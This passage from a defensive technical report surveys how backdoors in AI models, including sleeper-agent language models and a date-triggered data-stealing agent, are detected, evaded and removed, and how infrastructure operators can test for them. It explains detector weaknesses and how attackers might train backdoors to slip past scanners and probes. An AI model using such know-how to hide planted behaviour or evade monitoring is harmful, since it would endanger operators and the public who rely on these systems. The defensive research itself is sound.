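The black-box version is the more immediate concern for infrastructure, because operators often can't inspect a vendor's model and, as Thapa and colleagues note, have limited time for testing. A dishonest vendor that hosts a model could add an ordinary signature check to the software around it, and customers couldn't feasibly ask enough questions to reveal the check.

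The attacker would still have to get a valid signature into the model's input. In a stream of temperature readings, that could mean controlling many digits across many sensors, and a utility that rounds readings to the nearest degree might unknowingly destroy the signature. Error-correcting codes can make such a trigger less fragile, but the attacker must still control enough of the input to contain it.

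## How well do methods for finding planted behaviour work?

Backdoors built without advanced cryptography often leave signs, but testers can look for those signs only in the parts of the system they can access. A vendor that trained its own model has the training data and earlier copies of the weights. A utility that downloads an open-weight model usually has only the weights, and a hospital that uses a hosted assistant sees only its answers.

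| What the tester can inspect | Main methods | An attack they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read the examples, or look for a group that the model handles differently | An edit to the weights after training |
| Weights | Look for unusual neurons, or run the model to reconstruct the trigger | An unfamiliar kind of edit, or a trigger that is an idea instead of a phrase |
| Internal activity | Watch for a pattern that accompanies the planted behaviour | A backdoor trained to avoid that pattern |
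| A trusted earlier version | Measure what changed | A backdoor already in the earlier version |
| Outputs alone | Check answers and actions | A trigger that never comes up during testing |

### Screening training data

The simplest way to screen a dataset is to read it or have another model read it. This works badly when the poisoned data looks ordinary. Boisvert and colleagues found that guardrail models missed nearly all of the agent traces they had poisoned directly.

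Another approach examines how the trained model handles each example. Take the vendor whose maintenance alerts include 300 with an unusual equipment code and a false "routine" label. The vendor could:

1. train the model, run every training alert through it and record the activity inside the model;
2. take all the alerts labelled "routine" and group those that produced similar activity;
3. read the alerts in any small, separate group;
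4. delete the poisoned ones and train a new model.

The poisoned alerts may form such a group because the model classifies them by the code and other routine alerts by their mild symptoms. Alerts from one site with old equipment could also form a group, so somebody still has to read the alerts in each group. The method is also better suited to models that choose among a few labels than to models that write text.

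Zeng and colleagues point out that these defences need the training data, which a Lazarus edit leaves untouched. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds that an attacker might delete the poisoned data before an auditor arrives. Buyers rarely have the training data, so the US TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A tester who has the weights can search for an input that sets off the backdoor. Suppose a buyer receives the stop-sign detector from the BadNets experiment and doesn't know about the yellow square. The buyer picks a suspected wrong answer, such as "speed limit", and runs a program that adjusts a small patch until the detector gives that answer when the patch is pasted onto other signs. The buyer then tries the patch on new photographs, and repeats the search for the other possible answers. If a small patch makes the detector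 label nearly every sign as a speed-limit sign, the detector may well have a backdoor.

This method, called trigger inversion, assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Reese and colleagues warn that it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same answer or when the trigger looks like normal data. It also takes a lot of computing power.

TrojAI, which began in 2020, tested such methods on a large scale. Teams from universities and companies submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on models the teams could not see. The final report, published in February 2026, gives trigger-inversion results from 17 rounds of testing. The main measure is AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector.

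| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Smaller language models, for tasks such as judging sentiment or answering questions | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 |
| Android app analysis | 1 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic detection | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

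These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they show the best team in each round and because Reese and colleagues count trigger inversion as successful in just over half of TrojAI's rounds. In one image round, the best team scored 0.93 and another scored 0.61. The weakest result in the table is for network traffic, which is also the task closest to protecting an operator's OT network.

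The perfect score for large language models is surprising, since Reese and colleagues call such models a "security crisis" and say they make traditional detection methods obsolete. One explanation is that the round was easier than real life, because every trigger in it had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later took four detectors that had scored perfectly and ran them on 12 of the models NIST had trained that missed this standard. The detectors' performance varied widely, and at worst was about as good as guessing. In a question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors barely affected detection. An attacker who needs only an occasional success might therefore choose a weak backdoor, but it would not always be harder to find.

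The programme also found "natural Trojans", which are weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut. A model whose training images show cows only on grass may label any grassy field a cow. Trigger inversion can find such a weakness and flag a model that nobody altered.

### Searching for a phrase

Triggers are much harder to search for in text than in images. A program can change a pixel's colour slightly and check whether the result improves, but it cannot change a word by a small amount in the same way. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are over $3\times10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers.

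Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to see what a tester could find. The tester had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model. Three search methods used the model's internal calculations to improve a phrase, but never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, phrases that can make even an unaltered model misbehave.

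Trying tokens one at a time worked better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had made sure the trigger was among the candidates. A real tester could try every token in the vocabulary but not every phrase, so the result mainly applies to single-token triggers.

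A high rank can also be misleading. In one backdoored model, the trigger stopped refusals 97% of the time, but half of the other tokens did so at least 53% of the time. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers calculated

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

Here $B$ is how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusing, $\theta$ is its weights and $x$ is the input. $M$ describes how a change in the input alters the weights' influence on refusing, and $\sigma_1$ is the size of the largest such effect. The ratio $\rho(c)$ compares a prompt containing candidate $c$ with the same prompt without it. A planted trigger bypasses the model's normal way of refusing, so it should make the ratio small.

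Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the method's description gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the researchers may have adjusted the cut-off to suit these models.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that gets its candidates from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the Microsoft team found that backdoored ones often memorise the poison especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

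1. **Leak.** It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects the text that the model writes under 510 different settings.
2. **Find repeats.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring.
3. **Score.** It places each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Check.** It adds the ten best candidates to other prompts and compares the answers with the model's normal ones.

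The score in the third step is

$$L(x)=\operatorname{mean}_{p}\big[\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $x$ is the candidate, $p$ is an ordinary prompt and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each part. $L_{\mathrm{attn}}$ measures how much the model connects the rest of the prompt with the candidate. $L_{\mathrm{ent}}$ mainly measures how unpredictable the answer is, and $L_{\mathrm{div}}$ measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt and switches to the planted response.

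The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues first tested backdoors that made a model repeat one hostile sentence.

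| Model | Backdoored versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |

One scanner found 36 of 41 models with planted behaviour and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In one of those five, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

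The team trained 39 of the 41 models on the same trigger and the same sentence, so the set is less varied than it looks. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour is true of the search but not of the final check, which used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. A tester worried about an assistant that plays down pump faults would need a measure for that behaviour.

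### Triggers without a fixed phrase

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released trigger scanner on 18 models whose backdoors had no trigger phrase. These models gave biased answers whenever they performed a certain task. The scanner, which samples text from each model under 510 settings, flagged none of them, although the text from every model contained fragments of the bias. A person reading that text might have noticed something that was not reflected in the scanner's score.

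Memorised poison can also appear too rarely in a model's output to be found. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in a fictional series. The researchers drew 512 short samples from the model without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. This experiment tested only the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner.

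Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the planted action to a trigger with a meaning, such as a message that the year is 2028. They adjusted the model's internal activity until the model produced the action, then looked for the idea the adjustment represented. The method worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Looking for edits in the weights

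Some detectors examine the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues found that this was fast and worked best on small models when the tester had reference models for comparison. In large models, the signs of a backdoor became too faint to distinguish from normal variation.

The Lazarus attack is an exception because it concentrates the change in a few neurons. Each neuron in the models that Zeng and colleagues studied has two lists of input weights and one list of output weights. Their detector examines the last layer of neurons for five features:

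- The two input lists point in nearly the same direction.
- The output list strongly favours one token.
- The output weights are unusually large.
- The combined size of the three lists is unusually high or low.
- All three lists rank near the top, or near the bottom, of their layer in size.

The first three features follow from how the attack works, and the last two came from studying how AI models inspected edited files. The researchers had 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. They used 151 of these to fit a formula that combines the features, then tested it on the other 66. The detector has no clean copy of the model it is checking.

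Zeng and colleagues also gave each of the 217 models to two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each system had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model.

| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three features from the attack's design | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Two features from AI inspections | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| All five features | 91.4% | 9.7% |
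| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |

The AI systems made few false accusations but were poor at clearing models. Astra gave no decision on 99% of the clean ones. Opus cleared 93% of them, but also 41% of the edited ones. A utility could take an accusation from either system seriously, but should not rely on a clean verdict from Opus.

The detector's 91.4% result is for a type of attack it had been fitted to recognise. All 114 edited models were made from three original models, using two kinds of trigger and different settings of the same editing method. The models were divided at random between fitting and testing, so most of the edited models in the test probably closely resembled some of those used to fit the detector's formula.

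The Lazarus detector checks the neurons of the last layer, so it could miss an edit elsewhere in the model. For example, Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2 by changing the weights that turn tokens into numbers and back, and the detector would probably miss that change.

### What an alarm means

A detector can catch most altered models and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one model in 1,000 on a public site contains a Lazarus edit, and the site scans 100,000 models using the five-feature detector. It would flag about 91 of the 100 altered models. It would also flag 9.68% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is about 9,670 false alarms. The chance that a flagged model is really altered is

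$$\frac{0.001\times0.9143}{0.001\times0.9143+0.999\times0.0968}\approx0.009,$$

or about 0.9%. The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many models contain such edits.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain too, because it is based on only 31 clean models, 3 of which the detector wrongly flagged. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%, which would put the share of correct alarms anywhere from about 4% down to 0.4%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one clean model in 1,100. By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take tests on about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

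An alarm is more likely to be correct when there is already a reason for suspicion. If one in ten models from a certain uploader contained an edit, about 51% of the detector's alarms on that uploader's models would be correct. A second test helps too. If Astra also flagged a model that the detector had flagged, and the two tests made mistakes independently, the chance of an edit would rise from 0.9% to about 41%. In practice, the tests may make some of the same mistakes, because two of the detector's features came from studying AI inspections.

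When a detector supplies a trigger, anyone can try it and see what happens, so a false alarm can be dismissed in minutes, without a long investigation.

### Comparing with a trusted version

Comparing hashes is enough to check a model that should be identical to the official release. It doesn't help when the vendor has fine-tuned the model, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights.

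Zeng and colleagues recommend subtracting the original weights from the new ones and looking at how the changes are distributed. Fine-tuning usually spreads small changes widely, while a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few neurons. Tanveer's version of this test measures the change in each row of weights and flags any row more than three standard deviations above the average. The altered Phi-2 reached 226 standard deviations, even though its behaviour on the reference prompts had hardly changed.

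The test worked less well on a model trained on poisoned data. Tanveer fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.2-3B, one on clean data and one on data that planted a backdoor. The test flagged both copies. Their largest changes were 14.1 and 14.6 standard deviations, and training had altered the same number of weight tables in each. The test therefore detected fine-tuning but did not distinguish malicious training from clean.

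Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without an earlier version. It tries rare and special tokens, records unusual activity, and searches the model's answers for requests to run programs or download files. It gives one of three verdicts:

| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 altered models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

A verdict of "suspicious" gives an operator almost no information, because every clean model received it. "Backdoored" is more useful because it comes with evidence, such as a rare token that makes the model ask to open Notepad. But Tanveer adjusted the rules while looking at these same models, so the rules may work less well on new ones.

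### Watching internal activity

A model's internal activity can reveal a backdoor at the moment it activates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a score, to the sleeper-agent models. The probe separated triggered inputs from others with an AUC above 0.99, even though the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

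Such a probe doesn't help much before deployment, because the tester still has to supply an input that activates the backdoor. It is more useful for monitoring a model in operation. A utility running its own model could withhold an answer whenever the probe's score rose, without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a different model family, or a backdoor trained to avoid a known probe, might not produce the same signal.

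In TrojAI's results, how well probes worked depended on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Their average AUC was 0.998 when the planted response always came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger.

A signal that reveals a trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate features, to study models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the change of language. Turning off certain other features suppressed the change.

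### Testing through outputs alone

A customer of a hosted model cannot use any of these methods unless the vendor cooperates. Microsoft says that its scanner needs the model's files.

ICLScan, which is designed for this situation, puts a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model follows it. The theory is that a second backdoor is easier to plant in a model that already has one. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested ICLScan on 36 backdoored models. It found 13, compared with 31 for Microsoft's scanner, and found none when the tester didn't already know exactly what the planted behaviour was.

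Changes in general benchmark scores may also hint at planted behaviour. In the ToxScreen experiments, planting a backdoor that changed the tone of answers shifted scores on a truthfulness test by up to 10 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could monitor for such shifts. But they measured each shift against a clean model with matching training, which a customer would not have.

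Checking what an agent does is more practical. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained to add a data-stealing tool call when the system date was in 2026. The defence inspects the agent's tool calls, so it needs neither the weights nor the training data. A hospital could use the same idea to block any call that sends patient records to an unfamiliar address. Inspecting tool calls wouldn't help with an assistant that only gives bad advice.

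### Attackers who know the detector

Most of these detectors were tested on attacks that were not designed to evade them. Someone who knows how Microsoft's scanner works could train a model so that only the exact, full trigger sets off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether a backdoored model can be trained to imitate the original on clean inputs, which is meant to defeat detectors that look for drift in ordinary behaviour. Excluding one model that the training ruined, backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time with the trigger, and only 3% of answers without it were negative. Backdoors that stopped refusals worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the imitation training. This training also roughly doubled the computing needed. Trying to evade a detector can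 therefore weaken a backdoor and require more computing, but the experiment did not test whether a detector would miss the backdoors.

A Lazarus attacker faces a similar trade-off, because the edited neuron needs large output weights to make the model produce its token, and large output weights are a warning sign. Zeng and colleagues prove that some edits must be detectable, but only under certain conditions, including that the attacker edits one neuron for each token of the command. They didn't test the detector against an attacker trying to evade it.

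### Removing a backdoor

Pruning switches off parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than useful abilities do. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this in models with a backdoor that stopped refusals. Switching off half of the attention heads, which connect different parts of a text, reduced attack success from about 21% to 10%. Switching off half of the neuron layers reduced it to 7%. But scores on a general knowledge test fell from about 0.58 to 0.44. Guessing would score 0.25, so the models lost around 40% of their advantage over guessing.

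The same pruning failed on backdoors that made answers negative. Removing half of those parts reduced attack success from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge. Removing 90% raised attack success to between 61% and 81% and reduced knowledge scores to the level of guessing. Even where pruning weakened a backdoor, it left the model too damaged to be useful.

TrojAI had better results with a network that corrects a model's internal activity as it runs. In tests on traffic-sign classifiers with patch triggers, the attack still worked on 24% of triggered images after simple pruning, which also reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. With the correcting network, the attack worked on 7% of triggered images, and clean models were 98% accurate. The team had trained that network on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, and gave it 300 reference images. An operator with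 one unusual model would not have a collection of similar classifiers to train on.

Ordinary retraining removes only some backdoors. A newer method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

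In all these experiments, the researchers could check whether removal had worked because they had planted the trigger. An operator who never found the trigger can't run that check. An operator who did find it should also test related phrases, because a repair that stops the model responding to the known trigger could leave others working. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and in one model the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, up to 97% of the time.

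Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing planted behaviour is still an unsolved problem and that a treated model may still have hidden weaknesses. An operator with a clean copy from before the alteration is usually better off restoring it than trying to repair the altered model.

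## What must a robustness test for upstream manipulation cover?

No known method finds every backdoor, and nobody can be certain that one has been removed. An operator therefore needs a test that searches for manipulation and also measures what would happen if the search missed it. The search mostly examines the model, but the consequences of a miss depend more on the surrounding system, including who checks the model's output and how quickly staff can stop using the model.

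### Combined attacks and single-model tests

Thapa and colleagues argue that infrastructure needs "compositional robustness", meaning evidence that a system stays acceptably safe when several attacks and operating stresses interact. Most studies test a single model against a single kind of attack under controlled conditions. A real attacker might combine a poisoned model with false sensor readings and an insider's help, and time the attack to coincide with a storm.

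Testing safeguards separately can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose a switching assistant resists 90% of attacks, a software check blocks 90% of the dangerous recommendations that result from the rest, and the operator rejects 90% of those that pass the check. If the safeguards fail independently, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. But an attacker who alters the equipment records used by both the assistant and the check may defeat both. If so, only the operator remains, and one attack in ten succeeds. The physics check in Xia's experiment had this weakness.

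Thapa and colleagues base their argument on a literature review, and they list realistic test environments for infrastructure among the open research problems. Combined tests are also numerous, because the AI supply chain has eleven parts, which gives 55 pairs and 165 sets of three to attack. Varying the weather or the time of day adds more. A result from one utility's control room may not apply to another's. When a combined test fails, it can be hard to work out which part to fix.

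Narrower model tests are easier to repeat and compare. The TrojAI programme could rank detectors from rival teams because NIST ran them all on the same hidden models. According to Reese and colleagues, those comparisons also showed that a technique that worked on images often failed on language, and that adapting it took significant work.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes Mjölnir, a testbed built to compare the robustness of AI models (CESER is the department's energy cybersecurity office). Utilities and vendors can upload a model, attack it in various ways and measure its robustness against that of alternatives. If a vendor sells one forecaster to forty utilities, one thorough test of it could benefit all of them.

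An operator can run narrow tests on every new version and save combined tests for a few scenarios, ideally those where several safeguards depend on the same data, supplier or person.

### Who could alter what, and which version to test

A test plan starts with a list of the system's parts and the people who could change each one. For a hospital's patient-risk model, those people might include the vendor's engineers, the contractor who labels the records, the maintainers of open-source libraries and the hospital's own database staff. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for defending AI developers against backdoors, divides a typical attack into two phases. The attacker first gains access through a network intrusion, stolen credentials or an insider, then uses it to sabotage or subvert the model's development.

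The tester can list what access each person has and which log would reveal a change. The list will make some problems obvious, and the operator can fix some of these without any expertise in AI, such as a folder of training data that twenty people can edit without leaving a record. The list also helps set priorities. If only the vendor can change an assistant's weights but any contractor can edit the manuals it reads, the manuals deserve attention first.

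The tester then has to obtain the exact version that will go into service, including the compressed weights, chat template, wrapper, settings and libraries, and record the files' hashes. Results for a hosted model may go out of date without the customer knowing, because the vendor can replace the model at any time.

### Dates, equipment names and rare plant states

Random test inputs rarely contain a trigger, but an operator can guess some likely ones. Someone who wants to harm a particular grid has reason to choose a condition that will occur there, such as a date, a storm or the name of a substation. Zeng and colleagues open their paper on Lazarus with an agent that misbehaves when its input contains the date 1 January 2027.

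A tester can check for such triggers with paired inputs, by changing one detail of an ordinary input that should not affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes. If an assistant rates a fault as urgent at pump P-17, it should rate the same fault as urgent at an identical pump, P-18. If the ratings differ, the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing which rating is right. Some details do matter. Electricity demand often falls on public holidays, for example, so the tester may have to compare an unexpected change in a forecast with past years or another model's answer.

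Suppose a utility has 4,000 named pieces of equipment and wants to check every date in the next two years. Testing each name and each date once takes 4,730 runs, or about 79 minutes at one run per second. Testing every combination of name and date takes nearly 34 days, and adding 50 plant states raises this to more than four and a half years. A utility can therefore check many single conditions but only a small share of the combinations, and should choose the combinations in which a failure would do the most harm.

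Rare operating states need particular attention because past records contain few examples of them. They include restarting a grid after a blackout, running a water plant with a safety device bypassed, and moving patients during a hospital power cut. Engineers can reproduce many such states in a simulator. The test network should use the real names of equipment and servers, in case one of them triggers the manipulated behavior. Testers also need to change the date everywhere the model might read it.

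The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to language models and agents in power systems and OT. Users can vary the instructions, tools or environment and measure the effect, much as a tester does with paired inputs. They can also make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. Increasing the difficulty this way helps show how much missing data an assistant can handle, but it is less useful for finding a backdoor, which may have no effect until the exact trigger appears.

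### Comparing an update with its predecessor

When a component is updated, the tester can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, including the altered dates and equipment names, and an engineer can examine the cases where their answers differ most. These differences are more informative than a change in average accuracy, which can hide a large change in one group of cases, such as the speed-limit signs in the BadNets experiment.

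The GridTroj experiments of Chen and colleagues show that a check of average error can easily miss a backdoor. On four test networks, the backdoored forecaster's mean absolute error on clean inputs was about 4% to 16% higher than a clean model's. A utility that rejected any model more than 10% worse than its predecessor would have caught the backdoored model on only one of the four networks. A vendor could hide even that difference by including a real improvement in the same update.

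The tester should also compare each update with a fixed older version, which would reveal gradual decline. If a utility accepts any update whose error is up to 1% higher than the previous version's, the error can grow by nearly 13% over twelve monthly updates without any of them failing the test.

Before relying on an update, the operator can run it beside the current version for a few weeks without acting on its output. This trial exposes the update to conditions that nobody thought to simulate, but it will not reveal manipulation that is triggered by a date after the trial ends.

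### Planting known backdoors

An operator who finds no backdoors can't tell whether the models are clean or the tests are poor. Planting some backdoors helps to answer this. One team copies a model, plants harmless behaviours in some of the copies, and mixes them with the clean ones. Another team, which doesn't know which copies were altered, puts them all through the normal approval process.

Some of the clean copies should have had legitimate further training, so that testers can't succeed by flagging every copy that has changed. The altered copies should cover several routes of manipulation, including training data, weights, templates and wrappers. The exercise then tests the whole process, including whether anyone notices a mismatched hash and follows up an alarm. Zeng and colleagues similarly recommend testing agent platforms with backdoored models as well as with prompt injection.

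A test's result depends heavily on which backdoors are planted. Chen and colleagues trained two anomaly detectors on clean energy data and tried them on poisoned data. One had an AUC of 0.73 on data poisoned by the BACKTIME method but only 0.51 on GridTroj's, about the same as guessing. Checks for physically impossible values, such as solar panels producing power at night, could expose some of the older attacks but found almost nothing wrong with GridTroj's data. A team that planted only the older kind of backdoor would be too confident in its process.

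Small exercises also give imprecise results. If the process catches 18 of 20 altered copies, its true detection rate for backdoors of that kind could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Even if it catches all 20, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%. An operator can narrow the range by combining results from several years, as long as the process hasn't changed much over that time.

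The exercise is itself risky because a planted copy could end up in service. The planted behaviour should therefore be something harmless, such as printing a marker, and the copies should stay on an isolated network. Blocking their hashes on production systems adds some protection.

An operator can't test whether a vendor's staff would notice someone tampering with a model during development. *AI Integrity* proposes that the US government fund regular exercises in which expert teams attempt such tampering at leading AI companies. Its precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified US exercise in 1997. A team from the National Security Agency simulated attacks on critical infrastructure and military networks using only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment, and found the defences inadequate. An equivalent exercise for AI would show how well a company's defences work against the team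 testing them, but not that its existing models are free of tampering.

### Assuming the component is compromised

The next part of the plan assumes that every search has failed. The tester disconnects the model's output from the rest of the system, substitutes the worst output that its permissions allow, and sees what happens. In mathematical terms, the tester is trying to estimate

$$H=\max_{s}\ \max_{u\in U(s)} J(s,u),$$

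where $s$ is the state of the plant, $U(s)$ is the set of outputs the component could produce in that state, and $J(s,u)$ is the harm that remains after all the other safeguards have acted. The expression does not include the model's weights or the trigger. The result therefore applies even to a backdoor that no efficient test could detect.

Engineers can't test every possible output in practice, so they have to choose candidates. The output with the largest error is not always the most harmful. In the voltage-control task of Chen and colleagues, GridTroj changed the forecast less than BACKTIME did but caused nearly twice as much damage. GridTroj's designers had looked for the time of day when a bad forecast would do the most damage, and engineers should do the same when they test.

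A missing alarm can also be the most harmful output. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which uses a standard simulated distribution network, considers an attacker who suppresses real fault alarms or reports faults in the wrong place. A test of a fault detector should cover both attacks, because a missing alarm may leave a damaged line in service, while a false location sends the repair crew to the wrong place. For an agent, the tester should also try sequences of actions that are harmless individually but could cause harm together, such as disabling an alarm and later changing a pump's speed.

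The exercise should run on a simulator or test network with real staff, so that testers can time their response. Detection-to-containment time runs from the start of unsafe behaviour until staff confirm it is contained. Thapa and colleagues divide this time into detecting the behaviour, checking the alert, interpreting it, escalating it, approving a decision, acting, and confirming the result.

Suppose these steps take 1, 10, 15, 10, 20, 5 and 10 minutes, or 71 in total. Doubling the detector's speed would save only 30 seconds, while letting the shift supervisor act without further approval could save 20 minutes. The response is fast enough only if the total is shorter than the time it takes for harm to occur. A forecast for tomorrow might leave several hours, and a command to a valve only a few seconds. If people can't respond in time, the protection has to be automatic.

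Containment usually means switching to a fallback, such as a simpler forecast or manual control. The fallback fails the test if it uses the same false data as the model. CISA recommends setting thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems and including ways to bypass or replace the AI in existing safety procedures. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to work without it, so the exercise should have them use the fallback long enough to reveal problems, perhaps a whole shift.

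Rollback means restoring an earlier version. The tester should have staff do this from the stored files, because an old model may not run with newer software or data formats. Staff also need to decide how far back to go. If a backdoor arrived in March and nobody noticed until September, the August version would still contain it. An operator that keeps only the previous version could be left without a clean one.

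This kind of test shows how bad a compromise could be, but not how likely it is. If the result is unacceptable, the operator can reduce the model's permissions and run the test again. An assistant that can only display a recommendation has a smaller $U(s)$ than one that can open a circuit breaker.

### Testing with less access

The plan changes with what the operator can inspect:

| Part of the plan | Access to weights | Interface only | Sealed device |
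|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | Record the hashes of all files | Record the reported version and the answers to fixed questions | Record the hardware and firmware versions |
| Try possible triggers | Run many paired inputs and watch internal activity | Send paired requests through normal accounts | Feed simulated sensor signals to a spare device |
| Compare updates | Compare both weights and answers | Compare answers | Update the spare first and compare its behaviour |
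| Plant backdoors | Alter copies of the model | Alter the answers before staff receive them, or ask the vendor to run the exercise | Use a program that imitates a faulty device, or ask the manufacturer |
| Assume compromise | Substitute the worst output | Substitute the worst output | Substitute the worst signal |

The last row is nearly the same in every column, so assumed-compromise tests are especially useful to operators with little access. A water utility may be unable to inspect the model in its pump controller, but it can still test what happens when the controller sends the wrong signal.

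Mixing test requests with ordinary work makes it harder for a dishonest vendor of a hosted model to give testers a clean version. Testers can run a sealed device on a bench with simulated readings, but they also need to record its network traffic and try it with and without an internet connection.

Contracts can make some of these tests possible. CISA advises operators to ask vendors for control over when AI features are on, and to ask whether a product can run on site without a continuous connection to the vendor. It also says vendors should tell customers when they find signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. An operator that can't disable the AI in a device may have to replace the whole device to contain a problem, and the exercise should measure how long that takes.

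### A worked example with a load forecaster

Suppose a utility with a peak demand of 9,000 MW buys a day-ahead load forecaster. The vendor sends an updated model every month. The utility has the weights but not the training data. The current version's average error is 1.6%. The forecast arrives at 10 a.m., and the utility settles the next day's generator schedule at noon.

The thresholds below are illustrative and do not come from any standard. A real utility would base its thresholds on its own reserves, records and tolerance for outages.

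| Test | Illustrative condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Identity | The installed files have the same hashes as the tested files |
| Accuracy over the past year | Average error is at most 1.7%, and no season or time of day is more than 10% worse than in the reference version |
| Altered dates and station names | No unexplained change in the forecast above 1%, or 90 MW at peak |
| Old version against new | No unexplained difference above 3% in any hour |
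| Planted backdoors, once a year | The process catches at least 18 of 20 altered copies and wrongly flags at most 1 of 20 clean ones |
| Worst permitted forecast | No customer loses power |
| Detection to containment | Staff replace a bad forecast and confirm the replacement within two hours |
| Rollback | The previous version runs again within four hours and reproduces its stored forecasts |

Suppose the June update reduces the average error to 1.5%. It passes the accuracy test, but when the tester sets the date to 14 January, the forecast for 6 p.m. falls by 6%. That date isn't a public holiday, and the old version shows no such fall. The cause could be sabotage or a storm that cut off customers on 14 January in one of the training years.

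The update fails whether or not the utility can prove that someone tampered with the model. The utility can keep the old version while the vendor investigates, giving up 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, or about 9 MW at peak.

For the assumed-compromise test, suppose the scheduling software rejects any forecast that is too far below a simple backup forecast. The utility schedules enough generation for the accepted forecast plus a 3% reserve, and it has another 500 MW of generators that can start quickly. If real demand is $D$, the number of megawatts it still lacks is

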